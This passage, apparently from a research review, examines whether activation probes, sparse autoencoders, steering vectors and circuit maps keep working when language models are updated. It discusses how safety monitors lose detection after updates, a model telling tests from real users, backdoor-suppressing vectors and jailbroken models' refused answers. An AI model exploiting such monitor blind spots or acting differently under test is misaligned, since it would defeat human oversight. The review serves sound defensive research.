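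Kim and colleagues trained nine probes on shared vectors from the four source models, for properties such as toxicity and sentiment, and applied them unchanged to OLMo. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It averaged 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the source models. Probes trained separately on each source model's own activations averaged 0.963.

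Some of the nine tests are easy. The toxicity probe, for example, separates toxic online comments from news articles, so it could score well by recognising news. In four of the tests, both kinds of example come from the same dataset and have a similar form. On these four, OLMo scored 0.970 for refusal, 0.968 for sentiment, 0.863 for emotion and 0.853 for bias, an average of 0.91. Only its bias score was clearly worse than those of the source models, which all scored at least 0.956 on that test.

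The SAE on the shared space has 32,768 latents, with 32 active at a time. The team trained it on 400,000 shared vectors from the source models, without OLMo. They then compared which latents were active when OLMo and another model processed the same text. The Jaccard score, the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either, averaged 0.60 to 0.61. If s latents are shared between two sets of 32, the sets contain 64 − s different latents in total, so

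s / (64 − s) = 0.60, which gives s = 24

About 24 of the 32 latents therefore agree, whereas random sets would share almost none. The other eight could be near-synonyms or real differences, and the score doesn't show which. The source models agreed with one another equally well (0.59 to 0.61), so OLMo did no worse on this measure for joining late. The team's two example latents, for cardinal numbers and nationalities, score above 0.8, but they come from a group chosen for high overlap. The median among the 590 latents examined this way was 0.57.

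The appendix compares the shared SAE with SAEs of the same size, sparsity and training budget that the team trained on each model's own activations:

| Model | Added loss, shared SAE | Added loss, own SAE | Added loss, activation set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.268 | 0.090 | 4.823 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.349 | 0.061 | 6.794 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.284 | 0.078 | 6.579 |
| Falcon3 3B | 0.189 | 0.082 | 8.682 |
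| OLMo 2 7B | 0.398 | 0.128 | 4.485 |

Kim and colleagues' shared SAE adds two to six times as much loss as the models' own SAEs. On OLMo, it lowers the typical probability of the right token by 33%, compared with 12% for OLMo's own SAE. Kim and colleagues report that the shared SAE retains 94% to 99% of the utility of the models' own SAEs and call the drop modest, but their scale sets zero at the model's performance with the activation wiped out, which almost any SAE beats easily. The shared SAE and the models' own SAEs were all trained on very little data, and the comparison might look different for SAEs trained on billions of tokens.

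A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in words. The team also reused one that other researchers had made for Qwen2.5 7B. They attached Qwen2.5 to the bus, translated OLMo's activations into Qwen2.5's, and used the NLA to describe the translated activations. A classifier trained on descriptions of Qwen2.5's own activations then predicted which of the nine test sets each text came from. It was right 84.9% of the time for OLMo, compared with 95.3% for Qwen2.5 itself and 88% to 94% for the source models.

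Nearly all of OLMo's shortfall came from sentiment, where the classifier recognised only 3 of 50 texts (6%). The probe on the shared space did well on sentiment, so the information was probably lost in the translation to Qwen2.5 or in the description. Identifying one of nine kinds of text is also much easier than describing a passage correctly. For one medical article, the description from Qwen2.5's own activation mentioned findings from cancer prevention trials, while the one from OLMo's mentioned a debate about cancer and diet. The translation preserved the general subject, but an auditor couldn't rely on the details.

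In a final test, the researchers inserted a translated activation into the middle of another model and checked whether that model still predicted the same next token as it would have on its own. OLMo did in 72% to 78% of cases, and the other models did in 78% to 88%. The researchers replaced only the last token's activation, so the receiving model could still use its own activations for the earlier tokens.

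### How much fits in the shared space

The round trip through the bus preserves 98% to 99% of the variance in the source models' normalised activations, but only 73% in OLMo's. Kim and colleagues suspect that OLMo's width is the reason, since its activations have 4,096 numbers and the shared space has 3,072. A quick calculation supports them. Normalisation gives every direction about the same variance, so a space with three quarters as many dimensions should hold about three quarters of it. The other wide models that they attached follow the same rule:

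| Model | Numbers per activation | 3,072 as a share of the width | Variance preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 86% | 83% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 75% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 75% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | 60% | 59% |

The missing quarter doesn't matter much for ordinary text, since passing OLMo's activations through the bus raises its loss by only 0.043. But that figure is an average, and the bus could drop a rare concept without changing it much.

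### Which models can join

Before training the bus, Kim and colleagues screened the candidates. They fitted a linear map from each candidate's activations to those of Llama 3.2 3B and ran a retrieval test on 4,096 new positions. The rule was to keep any model that scored above 50%, and no model came close to that line:

| Kept | Score | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 99.6% | Yi 1.5 6B | 4.7% |
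| Falcon3 3B | 99.3% | Mistral 7B | 2.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 98.9% | Phi 3.5 mini | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.6% | Gemma 3 4B | 1.0% |
| | | Apertus 8B | 0.1% |

So the good results for OLMo come from a model that the team already knew to be compatible, and more than half of the candidates were not. The team acknowledges this and claims only that compatible models can share an interface. Still, one of the rejected models is Gemma 3 4B, so the bus can't use its published artifacts, which are among the most extensive for any open model.

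Nobody has explained why the scores split so sharply. A general failure of alignment seems unlikely, because Chen and colleagues got usable maps between two Gemma 2 models, and Gorbett and Jana got some between Mistral and Qwen models. The cause might be technical. For Apertus, the map from Llama explains 30% of the variance, but the map in the other direction does far worse than always predicting the average. A few extreme activations, like those that ruined the reconstructions in the 2024 transfer test, could cause this. The screen also used a simpler normalisation than the bus does. Attaching the rejected models anyway would be an easy and informative experiment, but the team doesn't report trying it.

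The team attached ten more models, with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, and all of them did almost perfectly at retrieval. But each belongs to the same family as a source model, so OLMo is the only added model from a different family. SmolLM3 3B, the successor to one of the source models, is the closest case to a real upgrade. The bus preserved 98% of the variance for it, but the team didn't test the probes, the SAE or the NLA on it.

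### Testing the bus on a frontier successor

A developer could run a realistic test the next time it replaces its largest model. It would train the bus and all the tools on its existing models and freeze them before the successor exists. It would then attach the successor and report the results whether or not the successor passes a screen.

The shared space would have to be much wider. Activations in Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, have 16,384 numbers, so by the rule above a space of 3,072 would hold about 19% of their variance. The developer would also have to choose the shared space's width before knowing the next model's width. If the space turned out too narrow, widening it would mean retraining the bus and every tool built on it, which freezing was meant to avoid.

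The main tests also covered only one layer per model. OLMo's reconstruction was about equally good a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model, but nobody has trained probes or SAEs at those depths, and a suite needs many layers. The activations came from the last token of each text. A token's activation doesn't depend on the text after it, so a last token can stand in for one in the middle of a longer text, but the tests left out positions where the tokenizers disagree. A monitor would have to work on every token of long conversations, including the special tokens that mark turns. Kim and colleagues trained the bus on web pages, instructions, code and mathematics problems.

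The comparison should include probes and SAEs trained directly on the successor, and it should measure added loss and how many harmful examples are caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. Even with an average AUROC of 0.959, there could still be a serious gap in detection at the low false-alarm rates needed to monitor millions of messages.

The developer should also check whether the shared space captures abilities that the older models lack. When a model joins, the loss pulls its shared vectors towards the average of the source models' vectors. If the successor distinguishes two situations that the older models treat alike, such as a real user and a safety test, that average is the same for both, so removing the difference lowers this part of the loss. The self-reconstruction term favours keeping the difference, but a shared space narrower than the model can't preserve everything. The developer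 could test whether such differences survive by planting a trigger in a copy of the successor, as in the test suggested for warm starts, and comparing a probe on the shared space with one on the copy's own activations.

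## Do probes and steering vectors transfer between models?

Compute is a poor reason to reuse a probe, because fitting a new one takes almost none. For a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a linear probe and an SAE with 65,536 latents have these sizes:

Probe: 4,096 weights + 1 bias = 4,097 parameters

SAE: 2 × 65,536 × 4,096 weights + 69,632 biases ≈ 537 million parameters

The SAE is about 131,000 times larger than the probe. Training it on 2 billion tokens takes 6 × (537 × 10⁶) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, not counting the compute needed to generate the activations. To fit the probe, a researcher might run an 8-billion-parameter model on 4,000 labelled prompts of 100 tokens each. That takes 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 400,000 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a thousandth as much, and the fitting itself takes seconds on a laptop. Steering vectors take just as little compute, since each is a difference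 between two averages.

The parts worth keeping when the model changes are the labelled examples, the choice of layer, and the score threshold above which a monitor raises an alarm. A label such as "this prompt asks for malware" stays true whichever model is used. The same labels may produce a better probe on a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of probes trained on a million labels fell from 0.286 early in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, to 0.111 in the released base model. On a test of whether statements are true, post-training lowered the error further for every number of labels tested.

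*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team assembled attacks, harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and conversations with several turns, and designed new kinds of probe because existing ones failed on long inputs. Their best probes classified requests about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The data and designs would still be useful for a later Gemini, even if the team had to refit every probe weight.

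### Does an old probe still rank prompts correctly?

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as killing a person and killing a Python process. The table gives the AUROC for each probe:

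| Base model | Base probe on base model | Base probe on reasoning model | Reasoning model's own probe | Base probe on chat model | Chat model's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

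The old probes lost at most 0.011, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe can still work after such a rotation because its score depends only on the activation's component along one direction. For example, if a probe's weights are (1, 0) and the average activations for safe and unsafe prompts are (0, 0) and (2, 0), the probe scores these averages 0 and 2. If fine-tuning moves the unsafe average to (2, 1.2), the direction between the averages rotates by 31 degrees, but the scores stay the same.

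Smaller updates did more damage in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan froze probes for four safety-related properties on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B chat models, then updated the models in twelve ways. Quantization, which Gupte and colleagues had not tried with SAEs, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters did so in 43% of tests, and in 54% when the adapters were added to a quantized model. About one in seven fine-tuning tests left the probe with an AUROC below 0.70.

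The damage depended heavily on which property the probe detected. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that separate safe from unsafe requests on XSTest. This is partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the models usually still represented the property.

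The choice of layer may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Duan tested six fixed layers and read only the last token, while Tsatsos tested every layer, picked the best, and averaged over eight tokens. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also selected a layer and averaged over tokens. In 18 comparisons at the selected layer, AUROC changed by at most 0.006, but at other layers it fell by as much as 0.106. Choosing the layer carefully on the old model therefore seems to help a probe keep working after the model changes.

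A probe can fail when the prompt changes, even if the model stays the same. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with the prompt it was trained on, but between 0.16 and 0.73 after researchers tuned the prompt. Adding meaningless padding of the same length lowered the scores by a similar amount. If a company changes its model and system prompt together, it won't know which change made a probe used for monitoring fail.

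### The threshold can fail while the ranking survives

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a working monitor also needs a threshold. Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises the scores of all prompts, benign and harmful, by 1.3, AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold now flags 15% of benign prompts.

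Shire and Kim found an almost identical case in practice. They trained probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones, and kept both fixed across 16 public model updates. Here are four of their 18 comparisons:

| Update | Change in share of benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 → its chat version | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
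| Gemma 2 9B → its chat version | × 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B chat v0.1 → v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

On average, the first Mistral update raised the share of benign prompts flagged from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 in the table is the average of the ratios from many random splits of the prompts, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these averages.) The share at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons, fell by at least half in one, and changed less in the other seven. Most failures involved probes trained on a base model, but the prompt format also differed between those updates and the others, so the kind of update may not be the cause.

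After the last update in the table, the monitor caught half as many harmful prompts and also raised fewer alarms. This is more worrying than too many false alarms, which are easy to notice, because it could look like an improvement. Duan's criteria, which use AUROC, would have passed all 18 probes.

Safety training may disturb a safety probe more than other training does. After 100 steps of fine-tuning Mistral-7B on general instructions, the probe flagged 1.4 times its target share of benign prompts at the worst layer, compared with 10.5 times after 100 steps on a safety dataset.

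The company can repair the threshold by keeping a set of benign prompts, running them through the new model, and moving the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them. With 1,000 prompts, this brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target on average in all nine cases from the first group of updates. The method needs no new labels, but the stored prompts have to resemble the company's real traffic. Moving the threshold also can't restore lost accuracy. For the Mistral chat update at the top of the table, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, slightly fewer than the 39.6% it had caught before.

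Duan's own repair fixes the ranking instead. It uses unlabelled text to fit a map from the updated model's activations back to the original's, then applies the old probe. In all 111 tests where a probe needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. But when Shire and Kim fitted a map of this kind with ridge regression, the false-positive rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case, so the threshold needs resetting even after the map is applied.

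This would matter for a system like the one Kramár and colleagues describe, which sends a prompt to a language model when the probe is uncertain. Such a system needs two thresholds. It treats prompts that score below the lower one as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and it sends the rest to the language model. If an update shifts the scores, the system could send far more prompts to the expensive language model, or stop sending prompts that need a second check.

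### Moving to a separately trained model

Probes and steering vectors need different maps to move to a model with different coordinates, as the earlier formulas for stitching show. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) calls the two rules the probe law and the steering law. Suppose model B's activations match model A's except that the first coordinate is doubled. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because the same change is twice as large along that coordinate in B. A probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), to cancel the doubling. The two vectors are identical in A but 37 degrees apart in B. They would still point in the same direction only if the map were a pure rotation.

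Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid fitting a map between each pair of models. They run 300 fixed prompts, called anchors, through every model and describe any activation by its cosine similarity to each anchor's activation. This gives 300 numbers whatever the model's width. For each of ten properties, such as refusal or sentiment, they compute a steering vector in several source models, convert the vectors to anchor coordinates and average them. If Â is the matrix of a new model's anchor activations, centred and scaled to length 1, and c is the average, the vector for the new model is

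v = Âᵀ c

v is a weighted sum of the new model's anchor activations. Kim and Han tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 chat models, treating each in turn as the new model. Probes trained on the other models' anchor coordinates had an average AUROC of 0.95 on the first four and 0.74 on Gemma. Accuracy at identifying which of the ten properties a prompt belonged to was 83% on the first four and 16% on Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing.

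As with the shared-space probes, some of these tests are easy because the two kinds of example come from different datasets. Where both kinds came from one dataset, the first four models averaged 0.95 for refusal and 0.88 for sentiment, but only 0.77 for telling anger from joy. The method also chooses the layer in each model where that model's own directions agree best with those of the other models, which seems to require labelled examples from the new model after all.

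Steering had mixed results on Mistral, the main test case. Switching from strong steering against refusal to equally strong steering towards it raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on the original kind of prompt, and by 43 and 46 points on two other sets of prompts. Random vectors had little effect, and the transferred vector sometimes produced more refusals than one computed in Mistral. Steering for bias had unpredictable effects with either kind of vector. On mathematics problems, steering changed the style of the answers but did not make them more accurate.

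Gemma's results may be poor because a few coordinates with very large values can dominate a cosine similarity, as Tsatsos found when comparing directions without rescaling them first. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that anchors can also help when the model family stays the same. After Qwen2.5 3B was fine-tuned for refusal, ordinary probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC, while probes based on anchors lost much less.

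Other researchers have used maps between models to transfer steering vectors. Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, trained such maps for models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They transferred vectors that make a model refuse harmful prompts or that suppress a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), and report that vectors from smaller models could steer larger ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its map using only the models' final weight matrices, without running any text. In most cases, vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models had similar effects in the 8B model. But transfer can work for one behaviour and fail for another, as with the language vectors of Chen and colleagues, which worked well for German but failed for Czech.

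### When aligned activations don't help

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to transfer a whole intermediate state, rather than a single direction, from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M while both models worked on the same question. Each of the 396 questions required combining several facts from a passage. The researchers took activations from about two thirds of the way through the smaller model, translated them with a linear map, and inserted them at the same relative depth in the larger model.

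By the usual measures the map was good. The translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the larger model's own, and the map explained 88% of the variance after scaling every activation to length 1. The larger model's answers were much worse:

| What the larger model used | Answers containing the right phrase |
|---|---|
| Its own activations | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, with the smaller model's written notes in place of the passage | 8.3% |
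| Its own activations plus a small translated vector | 9.3% |
| A partial blend of its own and translated activations | 4.9% |
| Translated activations only | 0.3% |
| Translated activations, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Translated activations from a different question | 0.5% |
| Random vectors of the normal length | 0.0% |

Removing the larger model's own activations and reinserting them changed nothing, so the insertion procedure wasn't at fault. The translated vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with the model's usual 68.7, but correcting this gained only about two right answers, so length was only a small part of the problem. The small gain from adding a translated vector is within the margin of error (−0.4 to +1.3 percentage points). That test was also very weak, because the researchers multiplied the vector by 0.01 before adding it.

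Even with a cosine similarity of 0.97, an activation of length 68.7 can have an error of length 16, which is passed on to every later layer. The similarity can also come mostly from a component that all activations share. Suppose the first coordinate is always about 10, and the second is 1 when the answer is Paris and −1 when it is Rome. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet they give opposite answers. Training a map to reduce average error puts little weight on getting such a small coordinate right.

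Transferring a probe or steering vector demands less of the map between models than replacing an activation with a translated one. A probe needs the map to be accurate along one direction, and a steering vector leaves the model's own activation in place, but a replacement must preserve everything the later layers use. Translated activations from the right question gave one to three correct answers, and those from a different question gave about two, so there is no sign that the larger model could use the question-specific information.

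The result comes from one pair of small models, tested at one depth on one task that the larger model was already failing. The larger model also had the whole passage as input, so the translated activations could help only if the smaller model had computed something that the larger one hadn't. The result doesn't rule out replacement in general, because Chen and colleagues' stitched GPT-2 models predicted ordinary text almost as well as the smaller model alone. Testing their kind of map on Zhang and Xin's questions would help show whether the map or the task caused the failure.

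### When is transfer better than refitting?

Refitting is usually better than transferring for anyone with a few hundred labelled examples. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, a probe fitted to the successor model beat the transferred one, by 0.006 to 0.033. Refitting also takes little data. XSTest has only 450 prompts, and Kim and Han computed each steering vector from 100 pairs of examples.

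Transfer makes more sense when the person with the new model can't get the labeled data. A hospital might share a probe for patient information but not the records it was trained on, and a laboratory might not want to circulate prompts about biological weapons. A team could also use an old probe with a reset threshold on the day of an upgrade while preparing its replacement.

Sometimes the new model refuses to give the answers needed as labels for refitting a probe. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) trained probes to predict base models' answers to questions that their chat versions refuse. When applied to the chat models' activations, the probes predicted many of the answers those models gave when jailbroken. Refitting the probes on the chat models would have required jailbreaking them first to collect the answers.

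A company without labels can check how often a transferred probe flags benign traffic, but it can't measure how many harmful cases the probe misses. If a hospital has labeled records but keeps them private, it could still run the new model on them and report how many harmful cases the probe catches.

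## Do circuit maps hold for later models?

A circuit map depends on many connected parts, so a new model can invalidate it in more ways than it can a probe, which depends on one direction at one layer. In the experiments so far, the overall method a model uses for a simple task often survives further training, while the components that carry it out change. For maps made of transcoder latents, researchers must also train new transcoders before they can map a new model.

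### How an attribution graph is made

Ameisen and colleagues make each graph for one prompt and one output token:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and the values of the active transcoder latents.

2. Replace each MLP's output with the transcoders' reconstruction plus an error term for whatever the reconstruction misses. On this one prompt, the result matches the real model exactly.

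3. Hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values. Each latent's score is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the error terms.

4. Calculate each contribution, which becomes an edge. If latent s has the value a_s and writes the direction d_s, its edge to a later latent t with encoder row e_t is a_s × e_t · (J d_s). The matrix J describes how the frozen attention heads and the residual stream carry a vector from s to t. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the edge is a sum over all the layers that s writes to before t.

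5. Prune the graph by ranking the nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output and removing the weakest.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organisations reviewed these graphs on Neuronpedia and give an example from Gemma 2 2B. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", latents for Texas activate first and then activate latents for saying "Austin". Direct paths also connect Dallas to Austin.

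Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, J leaves them unchanged, and the "say Austin" latent has the encoder row (2, 1). The "Texas" latent has the value 4 and writes (0.5, 0), so its edge is 4 × (0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1) = 4. The "Dallas" latent has the value 3 and writes (0, 0.5), so its edge is 3 × (0 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.5. If the error terms add 0.5, the "say Austin" latent has a score of 6, two thirds of which comes from the "Texas" latent.

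### Changing the model or the transcoders

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the "Texas" latent from 4 to 1 on this prompt. Its edge drops to 1, the "say Austin" score drops to 3, and half of that score now comes from the shortcut. The old graph is inaccurate for the new model, even if the transcoders still fit.

Now suppose someone retrains the transcoders without changing the model, and the "Texas" latent splits into one for the state's cities and one for its government, each with the value 2 and the old direction. The same influence now arrives through two edges of 2, but the graph has different nodes, index numbers and labels.

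Something similar happens in real models. Earlier research found evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. According to Lindsey and colleagues, attribution graphs for addition show latents that act like entries in a lookup table instead of this structure. As with SAEs, comparing circuit maps across a model upgrade therefore requires a baseline. Researchers could measure one for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, because Gemma Scope 2 includes CLTs trained from different random seeds.

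Sometimes no transcoders exist for the model of interest. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) studied how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. The researchers wanted to trace Qwen2.5-1.5B, among other models, but nobody had released transcoders for it, so they ran its responses through Qwen3-1.7B and traced that model instead. The graphs show how Qwen3 processes text that Qwen2.5 wrote, which may differ from how Qwen2.5 produced it.

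Each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. An audit that relies on graphs for 100 prompts would need new transcoders and 100 new graphs after an upgrade.

### What new transcoders cost

For a model with L layers, activations of d numbers and N latents per layer, the main weight matrices contain

Single-layer transcoders: 2 × L × N × d weights

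CLT: L × N × d + (L(L + 1) / 2) × N × d weights

The second term in the CLT formula counts a separate decoder from each layer to itself and to every later layer, so it grows with the square of the number of layers. For a model with L layers, a CLT is (L + 3) / 4 times as large as a set of single-layer transcoders. That ratio is 4.75 for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and about 16 for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62. With 16,384 latents per layer, Gemma's CLT would have roughly 177 billion weights, more than six times as many as the model itself.

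In a straightforward implementation, compute would also grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues made this growth roughly linear with code that skips inactive latents, but they still had to split the decoder weights across many chips. They released CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models.

Smaller projects have published their CLT training times. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training CLTs, reports 5 hours for GPT-2 (209 million tokens) and 17.6 hours for Llama 3.2 1B (307 million tokens) on eight H100 graphics cards. The trained CLTs explained about 75% of the variance. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), a CLT for Gemma 2 2B took 34.4 hours to train on one A100, compared with 8.2 hours for an SAE.

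The extra compute makes the graphs easier to read. McDougall and colleagues found that CLTs needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on an output. When Lindsey and colleagues compared the two designs on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters, CLTs also generally did better, but not dramatically. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends single-layer transcoders for attribution graphs, and suggests the narrowest ones because tracing large models can take so much compute. Single-layer transcoders are probably also the better choice for a team that expects to replace its model within a year.

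### The same algorithm with different components

Older circuit maps don't need transcoders because their nodes are whole MLPs and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer). To find the important nodes, researchers run the model on a normal prompt and an altered one, swap activations between the two runs, and see which swaps change the answer. Most of the evidence on whether circuits persist comes from these older maps.

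In a standard test called indirect object identification, a model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One algorithm for this is to find the name that appears twice, rule it out, and copy the other. Each step is a role filled by attention heads. Some heads detect the repetition, others pass on which name to ignore, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name. The exact components are the particular heads that fill these roles in one model. A later model might use the same heads, use different heads for the same roles, or solve the task in another way.

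In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the components of circuits, their roles and the algorithm they carried out as Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still do the task.

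The team checked the algorithm by disabling the heads responsible for one step and dividing the effect by the effect of disabling everything that could feed into the next step. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. It stayed stable when individual heads changed roles, and was also high in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But a share of 50% leaves half of the effect unexplained, and that half could have changed without affecting the test result. The team checked the algorithm only for this task and in one model family, and didn't study fine-tuning.

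Algorithms also seem to recur in models from different developers. Anthropic's researchers found multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and others later found the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Gemma. The Gemma researchers could reuse the idea, but they needed Gemma transcoders to test it.

### What fine-tuning preserves

In the same year, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how models keep track of objects. Their prompts list seven boxes and what each contains, then ask about one of them. The team found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that together matched the whole model's accuracy. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

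| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, only the 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with low-rank adapters | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. The roles and the algorithm also stayed the same. The algorithm finds the right object mainly by its position in the text. When the team inserted activations from a second prompt into the heads that carry position, the models tended to name the object in the position given by that prompt.

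The old map is less complete for Goat than the 89% suggests. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, but the old heads account for only 7 of them. When Prakash and colleagues traced Goat's circuit from scratch, they found 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. The old map leaves out more than half of the heads in that circuit, although the additional heads play the same roles.

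Llama-7B could already do this task fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, instead chose five kinds of mathematics problem that their models did badly at before fine-tuning. They measured only components and the connections between them, and found that the connections changed two to three times as much. Part of this difference is expected, because a component stays in the map as long as any one of its connections does. Still, a list of important heads is likely to stay accurate longer than a diagram of how they connect.

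A large overlap in connections doesn't guarantee that an old map works. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. The study mapped the strongest 5% of connections in the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two versions of each model shared 64% to 66% of these connections, almost as many as the maps for low and high irrelevant numbers shared within a single model (66% to 71%).

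The maps for low and high numbers were almost interchangeable, but maps from the other version of the model sometimes failed. For low numbers, the Qwen base model's own map recovered 92% of the effect, while the chat model's map recovered only 29%. Researchers would more often want to apply a base model's map to the chat model. For Llama, the base model's map recovered 17% of the effect in the chat model, compared with an already poor 41% for the chat model's own map. Transfer was often better for high numbers. Owusu and colleagues didn't test whether the roles or the algorithm had changed.

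### A larger change in training

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied a more drastic change. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, whereas a masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens in any order. Developers had made two diffusion models, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, by further training Qwen2.5 7B and LLaMA-2 7B. Kong and colleagues compared the 1,000 strongest connections before and after, using only questions that both versions answered correctly. The numbers of shared connections below follow from their overlap scores:

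| Task | Shared, Qwen → Dream | Average layer | Shared, LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Naming a later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

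Kong and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models largely kept the old pathways, or changed them only modestly, on the first two tasks, which depend mainly on earlier text. That seems generous, since LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA share only 162 and 102 of 1,000 connections on these tasks. The tasks differ more clearly in how the depth of the computation changed. On the last two, which depend on the whole answer or on text on both sides, the important computation moved about ten layers earlier. The study mainly measured components and their locations. It has weaker evidence about their roles, which suggests that individual components became less specialised.

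### Moving the entity-tracking map to a new model

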